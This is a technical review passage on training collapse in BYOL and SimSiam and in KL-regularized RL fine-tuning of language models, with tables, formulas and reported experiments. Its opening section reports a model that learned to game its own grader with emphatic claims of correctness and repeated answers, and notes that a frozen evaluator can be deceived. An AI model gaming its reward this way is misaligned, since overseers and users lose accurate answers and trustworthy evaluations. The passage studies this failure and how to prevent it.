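Rentschler and Roberts trained a model using its own judgment as the only constraint, with no KL penalty. At first, self-evaluation closely matched training on correct answers, with accuracy rising from about 30% to over 90%. When they kept training well past that point, accuracy fell sharply. The model had begun to write formulaic reasoning with emphatic claims that it was correct, or to repeat the final answer many times, and it graded these responses as correct. Because these runs had no KL penalty, we can't tell from them whether one would fail.

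Freezing the evaluator didn't reliably solve the problem. When frozen copies of two other small models, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, did the grading, accuracy peaked and then declined. Using the current model and three frozen ones together as evaluators smoothed the reward, but the same late collapse occurred. A frozen evaluator gives training a fixed target, but the best policy for that target may be one that deceives the evaluator. This is the same problem as the overrated answer in the one-in-a-million example, except that here there is no KL penalty to limit it.

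Giving the evaluator a small share of the correct answers worked much better. When Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 10% of the training questions, accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended run. With 1%, it fell only slightly. The model that writes the solutions isn't shown which questions these are, so it can't use persuasive phrases only on the others.

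The form of the reward may explain why true answers on 1% of questions were enough. The log-probability of "Yes" can't rise above 0, but it can fall very low. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a persuasive wrong answer raises this log-probability from −0.05 to −0.01 when the evaluator doesn't know the truth, and lowers it to −10 when the evaluator does. If the evaluator has true answers on 1% of questions, the deception gains about 0.04 on average and loses about 0.10, so a few labels can change which policy is best. With a reward that could only be 0 or 1, the deception would lose at most 0.01 on average. Rentschler and Roberts thus protected the model through the optimum, using labels in place of a KL penalty.

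### Leaving the answer tokens out of the update

Ye and colleagues instead changed the update. Their method, outcome-masked GRPO, still rewards agreement between final answers, but it applies the reward's gradient only to the reasoning and formatting tokens, not to the answer tokens. A model that answers "0" to everything would still get the highest possible reward, so the optimum offers no more protection than before. The method relies on the training dynamics, as BYOL and SimSiam do.

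With the mask, accuracy remained stable over ten passes through the data and close to the accuracy from training with correct answers. Removing the mask brought the collapse back. On Qwen2.5-7B, the masked method averaged 43.3% over nine benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for correct answers and 41.4% for majority voting. The majority-voting figure comes from that run's best checkpoint, before any late collapse, so the comparison understates the difference at the end of training.

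Partial masking shows that the strength of the gradient on the answer tokens matters. With a quarter of the usual gradient, training stayed about as stable as with none. With half, it gradually deteriorated, and with three quarters it collapsed rapidly. This is good evidence that direct reinforcement of the answer drives the collapse, at least in runs of this length.

The accompanying proof establishes only that masking stops the reward from directly raising or lowering the probability of an answer token. Collapse could still happen because the answer also depends on the preceding reasoning and on weights that the reasoning tokens share, so training could still produce reasoning that always ends in "0". Ye and colleagues looked for such a shift and found no sign that the reasoning had become uniform. In the version of the objective used for the proof, the mask also removes the KL penalty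 from the answer tokens, so the reference no longer restrains them directly and their stability depends on the update alone.

The reward in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* also depends on the steps before the answer. It is high when the intermediate steps already make the response's own final answer more likely than the answers from other samples. A collapsed model can still earn this reward. If every sample ends in "0", there are no competing answers, and every step counts as fully consistent. The method adds a bonus for unlikely steps to encourage exploration, but a model could earn that bonus by writing nearly random text before the fixed answer, which is how Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model behaved. The reward therefore permits collapse, although the paper's own experiments did not show it and gave good results, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reaching 68.2% on MATH-500.

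## What do longer training and stronger optimizers do to BYOL and SimSiam?

Only the update rule keeps BYOL and SimSiam from collapsing, so more optimization could undo that protection. Researchers have tried training for more epochs, optimizing more fully against each target, improving the predictor, and using more data or larger batches. Some runs lost accuracy without collapsing, and others showed dimensional collapse. Full collapse has been rare while the stop-gradient and predictor were in place.

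### More epochs

Chen and He trained the 50-layer network ResNet-50 on ImageNet with several methods for 100 to 800 epochs, then measured the accuracy of a linear classifier on the frozen features.

| Method | 100 epochs | 200 epochs | 400 epochs | 800 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam | 68.1% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 71.3% |
| BYOL | 66.5% | 70.6% | 73.2% | 74.3% |
| SimCLR (contrastive) | 66.5% | 68.3% | 69.8% | 70.4% |

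The longest SimSiam run took about four million steps, and accuracy was still rising. MMSelfSup, an open-source library, reports similar SimSiam results of 68.3% at 100 epochs and 69.8% at 200. Between 100 and 800 epochs, SimSiam gained 3.2 points and BYOL gained 7.8. SimSiam's smaller gain doesn't suggest that it was starting to collapse, because SimCLR gained only 3.9 points and its loss rules out a constant encoder.

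These accuracies exclude full collapse, which would give 0.1%. They don't exclude the loss of a few directions.

Each entry in the table is also a separate run with its own schedule, so the 800-epoch result doesn't show what happens when a 100-epoch run continues. For BYOL, Chen and He used a base learning rate of 0.45 and an EMA decay rate of 0.99 in the 100-epoch run, and 0.2 and 0.996 in the 800-epoch run. If the schedules have the same shape, the learning rate summed over all steps was only about 3.6 times as large in the longer run, despite eight times as many epochs.

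The linear model from the earlier section explains why longer training need not worsen a good solution. With augmentation noise $\sigma^2 = 1$ and weight decay $\eta = 0.04$, the predictor's multiplier $p$ for each direction has a stable non-collapsed value of 0.456. Near that value, a small displacement shrinks in proportion to $e^{-0.376t}$. At a learning rate of 0.01, a thousand steps are 10 units of time, and the displacement falls to about 2% of its original size. Displacements that upset the balance between encoder and predictor shrink more slowly, as $e^{-0.08t}$. Extra steps therefore bring the network closer to the non-collapsed solution. Ponce and colleagues proved in 2025 that when the encoder and predictor are linear, the resting points of both stop-gradient and EMA training are, in general, asymptotically stable, which means that training that starts close enough to such a point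 converges to it. Their proof doesn't need the simplifying assumptions of the earlier model.

Random batches add noise, which could eventually push a direction into the basin of collapse. The model's equation for $p$ describes downhill motion on a curve with a valley at 0 (collapse), a ridge at 0.044, and a second valley at 0.456 (the good solution). The ridge is 0.0058 higher than the good valley. At a weight decay of 0.12, close to the threshold where the good solution disappears, it is only 0.00008 higher, about 70 times less. If the noise has constant strength, the average time to cross the ridge grows exponentially with its height above the good valley. Very long runs should therefore be much riskier close to the weight-decay threshold than far below it.

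Removing weight decay doesn't fully solve the problem either. Without it, the good solutions in the model form a line along which $p$ stays at 0.5 and the encoder can have any size, so nothing pulls the encoder back if noise moves it along that line. This may be related to the BYOL results that Tian and colleagues cite, in which training without weight decay could be unstable.

Ponce and colleagues also ran a long test on video, using the code for V-JEPA, a method that learns from unlabelled clips with an EMA target. They trained one version with an EMA target and another with only a stop-gradient, each for 300,000 steps, or 1,000 epochs, compared with V-JEPA's usual 300 epochs. Neither version appeared to converge, although accuracy at recognizing actions rose for a time. But Ponce and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, so noisy gradients would keep the weights moving even around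 a stable point. We therefore can't tell from this test whether the weights were drifting away from a good solution or just moving around it.

Imbue (2020), in an appendix to its blog post on BYOL, described networks that collapsed at first but recovered with longer training. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a learning rate of 0.2 and weight decay of 0.00001, recovery began around epoch 100, but accuracy was still only 56% at epoch 320. A weight decay of 0.0001 sometimes allowed recovery, but other values did not. The linear model doesn't predict this, because in that model weight decay is what makes collapse attract nearby starting points. Imbue suggested that some optimizer settings, including methods that adapt the learning rate separately for each layer, bias the network away from collapsed solutions.

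### Solving for each target more completely

SimSiam normally takes one gradient step before it recomputes its targets. To test the effect of optimizing longer on the same targets, Chen and He computed and stored the targets for the next $k$ batches, took $k$ gradient steps, and then computed new ones.

| Steps between target updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68.1% |
| 10 | 68.7% |
| 100 | 68.9% |
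| One full epoch | 67.0% |

An epoch at their default batch size of 512 is about 2,500 steps. Even then, accuracy dropped by only 1.1 points, and none of these runs fully collapsed.

Within each round, the targets are fixed and the objective itself protects against collapse, because a constant encoder isn't optimal. If the targets are spread evenly in all directions, a constant output has an average loss of 0, whereas perfect predictions have a loss of −1. Training can collapse only if the targets lose their variety from one round to the next.

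We can use the linear model to check whether a perfect optimizer would cause this. Let the target encoder have weight $w$, and let the optimizer find the encoder weight $v$ and predictor $p$ that minimize

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p\,v\,x_1 - w\,x_2)^2\big] + \tfrac{\eta}{2}(p^2 + v^2).$$

Only the product $pv$ affects the prediction, so the cheapest way to obtain a given product under weight decay is to make the two weights equal. The exact minimum then has

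$$v = p = \sqrt{\frac{w-\eta}{1+\sigma^2}}$$

if $w$ is above $\eta$, and $v = p = 0$ otherwise. (A second minimum has both signs reversed.) The new $v$ becomes the next target, and the process repeats.

With the same values as before, a target weight of 0.1 becomes 0.173, then 0.258, then 0.330, and approaches 0.456. A target weight of 0.043 becomes 0.039 and then zero. The boundary is again at 0.044. Setting $v = w$ gives the same equation for the resting points as gradient training, so a perfect optimizer that treats the target as a constant changes neither the solutions nor the boundary. This calculation is only a simple illustration, but it agrees with Chen and He's results.

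### An optimal predictor can stop the encoder from learning

It is also possible to optimize only the predictor more strongly, which sometimes helps. When Chen and He kept the predictor's learning rate constant instead of letting it decay, SimSiam's accuracy rose from 67.7% to 68.1%.

Tian and colleagues tested the extreme case of this. For BYOL with a linear predictor, they calculated the predictor with the smallest squared error (slightly regularized) and used it instead of training one by gradient descent. After 100 epochs on STL-10, accuracy was 40.7% with an EMA target and 39.5% without one. The same linear predictor reached 74–75% when trained by gradient descent. Solving for the predictor only every second, third or fifth batch lowered accuracy further, to 32–36%.

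The linear model explains the failure. In it, the loss makes the embedding's variance $s$ along a direction grow at a relative rate of $2p\,[\tau - (1+\sigma^2)p]$, where $p$ is the predictor's multiplier and $\tau$ is the target encoder's relative size. Weight decay subtracts $2\eta$ from that rate. The best predictor for squared error has $p = \tau/(1+\sigma^2)$, which makes the bracket zero, so the loss adds no growth and weight decay shrinks the variance. A predictor trained by gradient descent starts with $p$ below this value, and the variance can grow until $p$ reaches it.

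A very fast predictor has nearly the same problem. If the predictor learns $\alpha$ times as fast as the encoder and there is no weight decay, the growth in $s$ is the growth in $p^2$ divided by $\alpha$. If $p$ grows from 0 to 0.5, for example, $s$ grows by 0.25 when $\alpha$ is 1, by 0.025 when $\alpha$ is 10, and by 0.0025 when $\alpha$ is 100.

STL-10 has ten classes, so a constant embedding would score about 10%, and an accuracy of about 41% isn't full collapse. It may not be dimensional collapse either, because the encoder may have learned very little without losing directions. In the linear model, weight decay shrinks all directions by the same factor, and BYOL cancels any shared shrinkage by rescaling its embeddings to length 1. The relative sizes of the directions would then stay roughly as they were at random initialization.

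Tian and colleagues' DirectPred also calculates the predictor but doesn't minimize its error. The full formula for each direction's multiplier is

$$p_j = \sqrt{s_j} + \epsilon\,\max_i s_i,$$

where $\epsilon$ is small. Consider a weak direction with $s = 0.01$, again with $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\tau = 1$ and $\eta = 0.04$. If $\epsilon$ is zero, DirectPred sets $p = 0.1$, and $s$ grows at a rate of 8% per unit of time. The error-minimizing predictor has $p = 0.5$, and $s$ shrinks at a rate of 8%. DirectPred predicts weak directions less accurately, which leaves the encoder room to strengthen them.

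DirectPred still has a basin of collapse. With $\epsilon = 0$, it follows the same equation as before, and directions with $\sqrt{s}$ below 0.044 still disappear. If the largest $s$ is 0.208, setting $\epsilon = 0.1$ lowers this boundary to about 0.023, so fewer weak directions disappear. On STL-10, this setting raised accuracy from 76.8% to 77.9%, but $\epsilon = 0.5$ lowered it to 75.1%.

DirectPred's advantage over a predictor trained by gradient descent grew with longer training on STL-10 but shrank on ImageNet. On STL-10, a version of DirectPred that set the predictor every five batches, with gradient steps in between, improved from 77.5% accuracy at 100 epochs to 80.3% at 500. The predictor trained only by gradient descent improved from 75.1% to 75.3%. On ImageNet, DirectPred led a trained linear predictor by 5.0 points after 60 epochs and by 2.5 after 300.

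### Small networks lose directions on large datasets

The long ImageNet runs all used ResNet-50. SimSiam does much worse with smaller networks. Li and colleagues trained it for 100 epochs using the original settings and got 30.0% accuracy with ResNet-18 and 16.8% with ResNet-34. BYOL reached 47.6% with ResNet-18.

The number of weights doesn't explain these results. A 26-layer network with 16.0 million weights and a 2,048-dimensional representation reached 61.7%, while a 50-layer network with 31.9 million weights and only 512 dimensions reached 17.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that the network can lose information at every narrow layer, so adding depth without width can increase that loss of information.

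To separate the effects of dataset size and training length, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 500,000 steps on different fractions of ImageNet. The network trained on 1% of the images saw each one about 10,000 times without any dimensional collapse, so repetition alone doesn't cause it. Collapse began at 5% of the data and was severe from 10% upward. They conclude that SimSiam loses directions when the network is too small for the variety in its data.

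Dimensional collapse and loss of accuracy didn't coincide exactly. A nearest-neighbour classifier was most accurate on the features from the 5% run, which had already lost some directions, and less accurate on those from the 1% run, which had lost none. The SimSiam loss on the full training set kept falling as the fraction of data increased, even after accuracy had started to drop.

Li and colleagues therefore measured collapse from the singular values $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ of the representations:

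$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_i}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}.$$

This is the area under the curve that shows what share of the total the largest $i$ values account for. It is about 0.5 if all directions are equally strong and 1 if only one is left. If half the directions have vanished and the rest are equal, it is 0.75.

Across 22 ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 models, a linear formula using the AUC and the training loss explained 95% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 21% for the AUC alone and 6% for the loss alone. The loss can be low because the network matches different views well or because it has discarded directions that were hard to predict, and the AUC helps distinguish these cases. The fit covers only two small architectures trained with SimSiam, so the formula may not apply to other networks or methods.

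Li and colleagues also measured the singular values during training. In ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, more of them moved toward zero as training continued, while ResNet-50 showed no such collapse. This is the clearest evidence that longer training can damage SimSiam by causing gradual dimensional collapse.

The linear model offers a possible explanation. If a small network can't match all the variation between views, the unmatched part may act like extra augmentation noise. At a weight decay of 0.04, raising $\sigma^2$ from 1 to 4 moves the boundary of the basin of collapse from 0.044 to 0.055 and lowers the stable value from 0.456 to 0.145, so good solutions are weaker and closer to the boundary. Li and colleagues point out, however, that the model makes no predictions about network size.

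Their remedy was to change the order of the data. They divided ImageNet into 100 chunks, each about the size that had not caused collapse, and trained on each chunk in turn before discarding it. The total number of steps stayed the same. They also tried a version that added each new chunk to the earlier ones, and a hybrid that switched to ordinary passes through all the data after 40 chunks.

| Data order | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
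|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated passes through all data | 30.0% | 16.8% | 68.1% |
| Growing set of chunks | 33.0% | 22.2% | 67.7% |
| One chunk at a time | 44.5% | 45.0% | 55.9% |
| One chunk at a time, then repeated passes | 48.3% | 50.3% | 67.6% |

The hybrid gained 18 points with ResNet-18 and over 33 with ResNet-34. As soon as training returned to the full dataset, its AUC began rising, which means the network was losing directions again, but it then recovered. The first phase seems to have given the network a safer starting point. ResNet-50 had no collapse to prevent, so training on one chunk at a time only made it forget earlier images. Li and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the method works.

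A separate experiment suggests that small networks can represent better features than they learn with SimSiam. In their supplement, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to reproduce the outputs of an already trained ResNet-50, and it reached 58.9%, almost twice its accuracy when trained directly with SimSiam. This took up to four times as much computing.

BYOL with ResNet-18 showed no dimensional collapse on the full dataset, and training on one chunk at a time lowered its accuracy from 47.6% to 44.2%. Li and colleagues attribute BYOL's stability to its EMA target. An EMA may therefore protect smaller networks from dimensional collapse, even though Chen and He found that BYOL with a large network doesn't need one to avoid full collapse.

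Increasing the learning rate gradually over the first ten epochs raised SimSiam's accuracy with ResNet-34 from 16.8% to 35.8%, but slightly lowered it with ResNet-18. SimSiam did worst on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Li and colleagues trained small ones with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, and got only 6–10% accuracy. They considered poor settings, the 384-dimensional representation and the architecture itself as possible causes but did not establish which was responsible, so we can't count these runs as evidence that AdamW causes collapse.

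### Larger batches and the EMA target

A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, which usually allows a higher learning rate. Chen and He trained SimSiam with batches of 64 to 4,096 images, scaling the learning rate in proportion. Accuracy was 68.1% at batch sizes of 256 and 512, 66.1% at 64, and 64.0% at 4,096. They saw no sign that batch size affected collapse. Plain SGD also works poorly with very large batches in supervised training, so the drop at 4,096 probably isn't due to collapse.

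BYOL has an additional setting to adjust because its target moves once per step. Suppose the batch becomes $\kappa$ times larger. Training then takes $\kappa$ times fewer steps per epoch, and the target updates less often. Busbridge, Ramapuram and colleagues (2023), in *How to Scale Your EMA*, worked out how to correct for this. Write $\rho$ for the fraction of its old weights that the target keeps at each step. If the trained weights $\theta$ change slowly, $\kappa$ small steps move the target weights $\xi$ to approximately

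$$\rho^\kappa\,\xi + (1-\rho^\kappa)\,\theta.$$

One large step should therefore use $\rho^\kappa$ in place of $\rho$. With SGD, the learning rate should also be $\kappa$ times higher.

For example, with $\rho = 0.996$ and a batch size of 4,096, the contribution of the target's old weights halves after about 173 steps, or 710,000 images. At a batch size of 32,768, leaving $\rho$ unchanged increases this to 5.7 million images, more than four passes through ImageNet. The rule gives $\rho = 0.996^8 \approx 0.968$, which restores the original lag. In the linear model, a target that lags too far enlarges the basin of collapse, so this correction could affect stability as well as speed.

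Busbridge and colleagues prove that, over any fixed training time, the difference between the small-batch and large-batch runs shrinks in proportion to the learning rate. The constant in this bound can depend on the length of the run, so the theorem doesn't guarantee agreement indefinitely. The rule also reproduces the small-batch run's behavior, including any collapse.

They used the rule to train BYOL on a vision transformer with AdamW at a batch size of 24,576, six times the baseline of 4,096, without losing accuracy. On ideal hardware, this would make training six times faster. But large-batch runs diverged, with or without the rule, unless the first 60 epochs used the smaller batch. After that period, EMA rates $\rho$ from 0.9 to 0.994 all matched or exceeded the baseline's accuracy, so in that test the exact rate mattered less than a stable start.

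Busbridge and colleagues found a stronger effect in DINO, a related method whose EMA network supplies soft category labels for the trained network to match. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they increased the batch size from 1,024 to as much as 4,096 partway through training. When they increased it gradually to 4,096, applying the rule reduced the gap from the small-batch run to about a third of what it was without the rule. When they made the whole change at once at epoch 100, training collapsed with or without the rule. Their plots show only accuracy and loss, so we can't tell whether this was full or dimensional collapse. The gradual and abrupt runs ended at the same batch sizes, which suggests that a sudden change in the update rule can itself push training out of a good basin.

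## What do longer training and stronger optimizers do to a language model held to a frozen reference?

With a fixed reward and a frozen reference, anything that raises the KL-regularized score brings the policy closer to the optimum, a guarantee that BYOL and SimSiam lack. Longer training and better optimizers should therefore help. In experiments, however, long runs with correct rewards have lost accuracy despite the KL penalty, and policies have ended up with less variety than the optimum. The penalty was too weak in some of these runs, and in others training never reached the optimum, sometimes because the code computed the wrong gradient.

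### The optimum when answers are simply right or wrong

A verifier is a program that checks a response and gives it a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the reference answers a question correctly with probability $A$. The optimum then answers it correctly with probability

$$\mu = \frac{A\,e^{1/\beta}}{(1-A) + A\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

As *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows, when beta goes to zero the optimum approaches the "filtered model", which is the reference with its incorrect responses removed. The filtered model's KL divergence from the reference is only $\log(1/A)$. For a question that the reference gets right half the time, the formula gives these values:

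| Beta | Accuracy of the optimum | KL of the optimum from the reference | Forward KL (reference from the optimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.69 | 4.3 |
| 0.01 | over 99.999% | 0.69 | 49 |
| 0.001 | over 99.999% | 0.69 | 499 |

As beta shrinks, the forward divergence grows without limit because the optimum almost never gives the wrong answers that the reference gives half the time. The ordinary divergence stays below 0.69 for any beta, however small.

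When beta is 0.1 or less, a long run should end with nearly perfect accuracy on any training question the reference solves reasonably often, and it should keep the reference's full range of correct solutions. A run that ends with low accuracy on these questions, or with a single solution to each, has missed the optimum. This prediction doesn't cover new questions, because the objective contains only the training prompts.

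### Long runs on mathematics problems

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, trained three small models on 8,523 competition-style mathematics problems. They compared GRPO, with a beta of 0.001, to DAPO, a related algorithm, and to their own method, PrAg-PO. Neither DAPO nor PrAg-PO has a KL penalty. PrAg-PO varies the wording and required format of the prompt during training, using 13 templates for two of the models and 35 for the third. The table shows average accuracy per question over five sets of test problems.

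| Model | Before training | GRPO | DAPO | PrAg-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.4% | 48.4% | 49.6% | 51.8% (step 2,480) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 53.5% | 56.5% | 57.6% | 62.3% (step 1,160) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.9% | 54.1% | 60.7% | 62.0% (step 720) |

These results come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show what happened later. The baseline runs broke down after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps. Their accuracy fell, and the entropy of their outputs often spiked and fluctuated. PrAg-PO continued to improve for more than 2,000 steps. Lu and colleagues call the breakdown collapse, but it differs from the collapse discussed so far because a verifier gives a degenerate model a low reward.

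They then trained with GRPO at a beta of 0.04, forty times the previous value. Training broke down later, but accuracy was much lower than with PrAg-PO. They plotted this comparison but didn't state the accuracies, the model or the step at which training broke down.

A model at the optimum would answer almost every training question correctly, so the optimum doesn't explain the breakdown at 0.001. If accuracy on those questions fell along with test accuracy, the run was moving away from the optimum, and the penalty was too weak to stop it. Lu and colleagues list two causes proposed by other researchers, a loss of entropy and a mismatch in numerical precision between the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model on them. Neither is part of the objective.

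They explain the lower accuracy at a beta of 0.04 by saying that a strong penalty keeps the policy too close to the base model. The formula doesn't support this for the unrestricted optimum. At that beta, the optimal policy would fail only about once in a billion attempts on a question that the reference solves once in a hundred. The explanation could still be right for a real network, which may approach the optimum slowly or be unable to change one answer without changing others. The shortfall would then come from training or from the network's limits, and a better optimizer might reduce it.

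Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, studied a run in which the training reward kept rising. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and saved a checkpoint just before its accuracy on AIME 2024 began to decline. They then used that checkpoint as both the starting point and the frozen reference for further training with several values of beta. They measured accuracy over 32 responses to each problem.

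Without a penalty, accuracy on AIME 2024 started to fall immediately. With a beta of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, it improved briefly and then fell. With a beta of 1, it stayed stable but didn't improve. When they used the original base model as the reference instead, performance deteriorated rapidly. (A later section covers the choice to move the reference.)

The training reward rose while test accuracy declined, which suggests that the optimizer was improving the objective as intended. The problem was that the objective didn't measure accuracy on new questions. A beta of 0.1 or less was too weak to preserve the model's general ability. At a beta of 1, even the optimum achieves only part of the possible improvement, such as the rise from 50% to 73% in the table above.

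Huang and colleagues also measured the KL divergence in both directions after 100 steps. A higher beta sharply reduced the divergence of the policy from the reference, but the forward divergence, of the reference from the policy, fell much more slowly and stayed disproportionately large. They conclude that the policy had concentrated on a few of the reference's solution patterns and dropped others, which the usual penalty allows.

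A large forward divergence is weak evidence for this, since the optimum has one too. In the example above, the optimum keeps every correct solution in its original proportion, yet its forward divergence is 4.3 at a beta of 0.1. Measuring the divergence over correct responses alone would separate the loss of wrong answers from the loss of good methods. The trend with beta is more informative. For the optimum in the table, raising beta from 0.001 to 0.1 cuts the forward divergence about a hundredfold and barely changes the reverse divergence. Huang and colleagues measured the opposite pattern, so their policies were probably still far from the optimum after 100 steps.

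### Does the penalty only slow training down?

Huang and colleagues call the decline in their runs over-optimization, a term from earlier work on learned reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model's ratings as the true reward, in place of human judgement, and trained smaller reward models on those ratings. When they optimized a language model against a smaller reward model, the true reward rose at first and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point. Adding a KL penalty worked much like stopping the training early. The language model stopped moving sooner, but the true reward at a given KL divergence didn't improve. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

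A penalty can't fix an inaccurate reward. When beta is small, the optimum itself can be bad, as in the one-in-a-million example, and may have a lower true reward than a policy from earlier in the run. Kwa and colleagues later showed that with heavy-tailed errors there may be no optimum.

The results with verifiers look similar. KL penalties of 0.04 in one study and up to 0.1 in the other delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. The reward was correct in both studies, so errors in a reward model can't have caused the decline.

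### A planning task where the penalty preserves variety

Small models make it possible to count how many correct solutions a policy still uses. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a network of 100 nodes. Given a start and a target, the model has to list the nodes along a valid path between them. They first trained it on ten random paths for each of about 20% of the reachable pairs, and the resulting model became the frozen reference. Then they continued with policy-gradient training, a basic form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a valid path.

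Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs and stayed there. Variety, measured as the number of different correct paths among 100 samples per pair, kept falling even after that, until the model produced only one path per pair. As variety disappeared, accuracy on new pairs also began to fall. With a penalty, the model kept many different paths, but its training accuracy stayed lower. A larger penalty increased variety and reduced training accuracy further. It also limited both overfitting and the possible improvement on new pairs.

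In the run without a penalty, every policy that always gives a valid path scores 1, whether it uses one path or many, so there is no single optimum. Wang and colleagues prove that once the model has stopped choosing invalid next nodes, each update on average leaves its choice among the valid ones no closer to an even split. The training dynamics alone therefore determine which of the equally good policies the run reaches, and they tend to produce policies with little variety.

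In the runs with a penalty, the optimum may explain the loss of accuracy. By the formula above, 90% accuracy requires a beta of 0.45 or less if the reference is right half the time, and 0.23 or less if it is right 10% of the time. Accuracy below 90% at a beta below the relevant limit would mean that training had missed the optimum.

Wang and colleagues also work out where training comes to rest with the penalty. If $q_{\mathrm{ref}}(k)$ is the reference's probability of choosing node $k$ next, the trained probability is either zero or

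$$q(k) \;\propto\; q_{\mathrm{ref}}(k)\,e^{p(k)/\beta},$$

where $p(k)$ is the chance that the trained policy completes a valid path after choosing $k$. This resembles the KL-regularized optimum, but it isn't the same policy. Suppose the reference chooses two nodes equally often, and goes on to succeed 90% of the time from one and 10% from the other. With a small beta, the optimum chooses them in a ratio of about 90 to 10, because success from the harder node requires larger changes to later steps. If the trained policy has learned to succeed from both, their values of $p$ are equal and it keeps the ratio at 50 to 50. The difference arises because the gradient Wang and colleagues use counts the penalty at each step separately and ignores how a choice affects the penalty at later steps.

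### When the network can't represent the optimum

The best policy that a restricted network can represent may have much less variety than the optimum. To see why, compare two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ under a right-or-wrong reward. If their accuracies are $\mu$ and $\mu'$, the difference in their scores is

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = (\mu' - \mu) - \beta\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

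When beta is small, almost any advantage in accuracy outweighs a difference in divergence. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* argues that a language model can easily learn to repeat one correct response, because it only has to make one token likely at each position. Reproducing all the correct responses in the right proportions requires coordinated changes throughout the model. If the network can't do this accurately, a policy that always gives the same correct response can score higher.

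The paper tests the argument on sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, which is true of 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The trained model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first token directly when it chooses the third. The reference has no such limit and produces valid sequences about 35% of the time. The paper trains the limited model by gradient ascent on the exact score, with no sampling noise.

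| Beta | Most likely sequences after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over many |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 0.05 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

The paper attributes this concentration to the model's limitation, which explains only part of it. Since the model's last token depends only on the middle one, a policy that always produces valid sequences can pair each middle token with only one first token, so it can use at most three of the nine valid sequences. For example, it can choose the first token at random and copy it twice, which gives 000, 111 or 222.

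Such a policy scores higher than one that always gives 000. Suppose the reference gives all 27 sequences equal probability. Always giving 000 then has a divergence of $\log 27 \approx 3.30$, and copying a random first token has a divergence of $\log 9 \approx 2.20$. At a beta of 0.1, they score 0.67 and 0.78. The filtered model would score 0.89, but the limited model can't represent it. With an uneven reference, using three sequences in proportion to their reference probabilities still beats using only one of them, at every beta above zero. The limitation therefore removes six of the nine valid sequences, and the training dynamics remove most of the variety among the remaining three.

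A second experiment in the paper supports this reading. Even with a model that could represent the filtered model exactly, gradient training from the reference ended close to a single sequence when beta was small. The strong initial push toward valid sequences concentrated the model's probability, and the weak penalty didn't reverse this. Starting from a solution already trained at a larger beta led to much less concentration. The result therefore depends on the path of training, as it does in BYOL, even though this objective has a good optimum. Lowering beta gradually during training would do better.

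The paper also fitted the limited model to the filtered model using the forward KL divergence. The fitted model kept more variety, but only about 39% of its outputs were valid, hardly better than the reference. When a network is this limited, training it on any objective sacrifices either variety or accuracy.

Large transformers are far more flexible than this toy model, so we can't use it to judge how much their limits matter in practice. A language model can in principle represent the optimum, but only if it can compute how likely each partial response is to lead to a correct answer. The paper cites proofs that, for some simple verifiers, certain standard models can't match the filtered distribution.

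### When the code computes a different gradient

Training software has several ways to estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses. Let $\rho = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ for a sampled token or response. Three common estimators, known as k1, k2 and k3, are

$$k_1 = -\log\rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\log\rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \log\rho.$$

The averages of k1 and k3 both equal the KL divergence. Many programmers prefer k3 because it usually varies less and is never negative, whereas individual k1 values can be. The average of k2 is close to the divergence only when the two policies are similar.

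An estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. When the policy changes, the average of an estimator $k$ changes for two reasons:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[k] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\log\pi].$$

The first term comes from the change in the value of $k$ for each response, and the second from the change in how often the policy produces each response. Adding the estimator to the loss gives only the first term, because automatic differentiation doesn't pass through the sampling. Subtracting the estimator from the reward gives only the second, because the software treats the reward as a constant.

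In the earlier example, the reference answers "12" with probability 0.9 and "0" otherwise. A correct penalty should therefore make "12" more likely if the policy gives that answer 50% of the time, and less likely if it does so 99% of the time. The table shows the average push on the log odds of "12" for each version of the penalty, before multiplying by beta. The last column shows results from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), which trained language models with k1 and k3.

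| Penalty | Push when "12" is at 50% | Push when "12" is at 99% | Training of language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact KL | +0.55 | −0.02 | – |
| k1 in the reward | +0.55 | −0.02 | Stable, highest accuracy |
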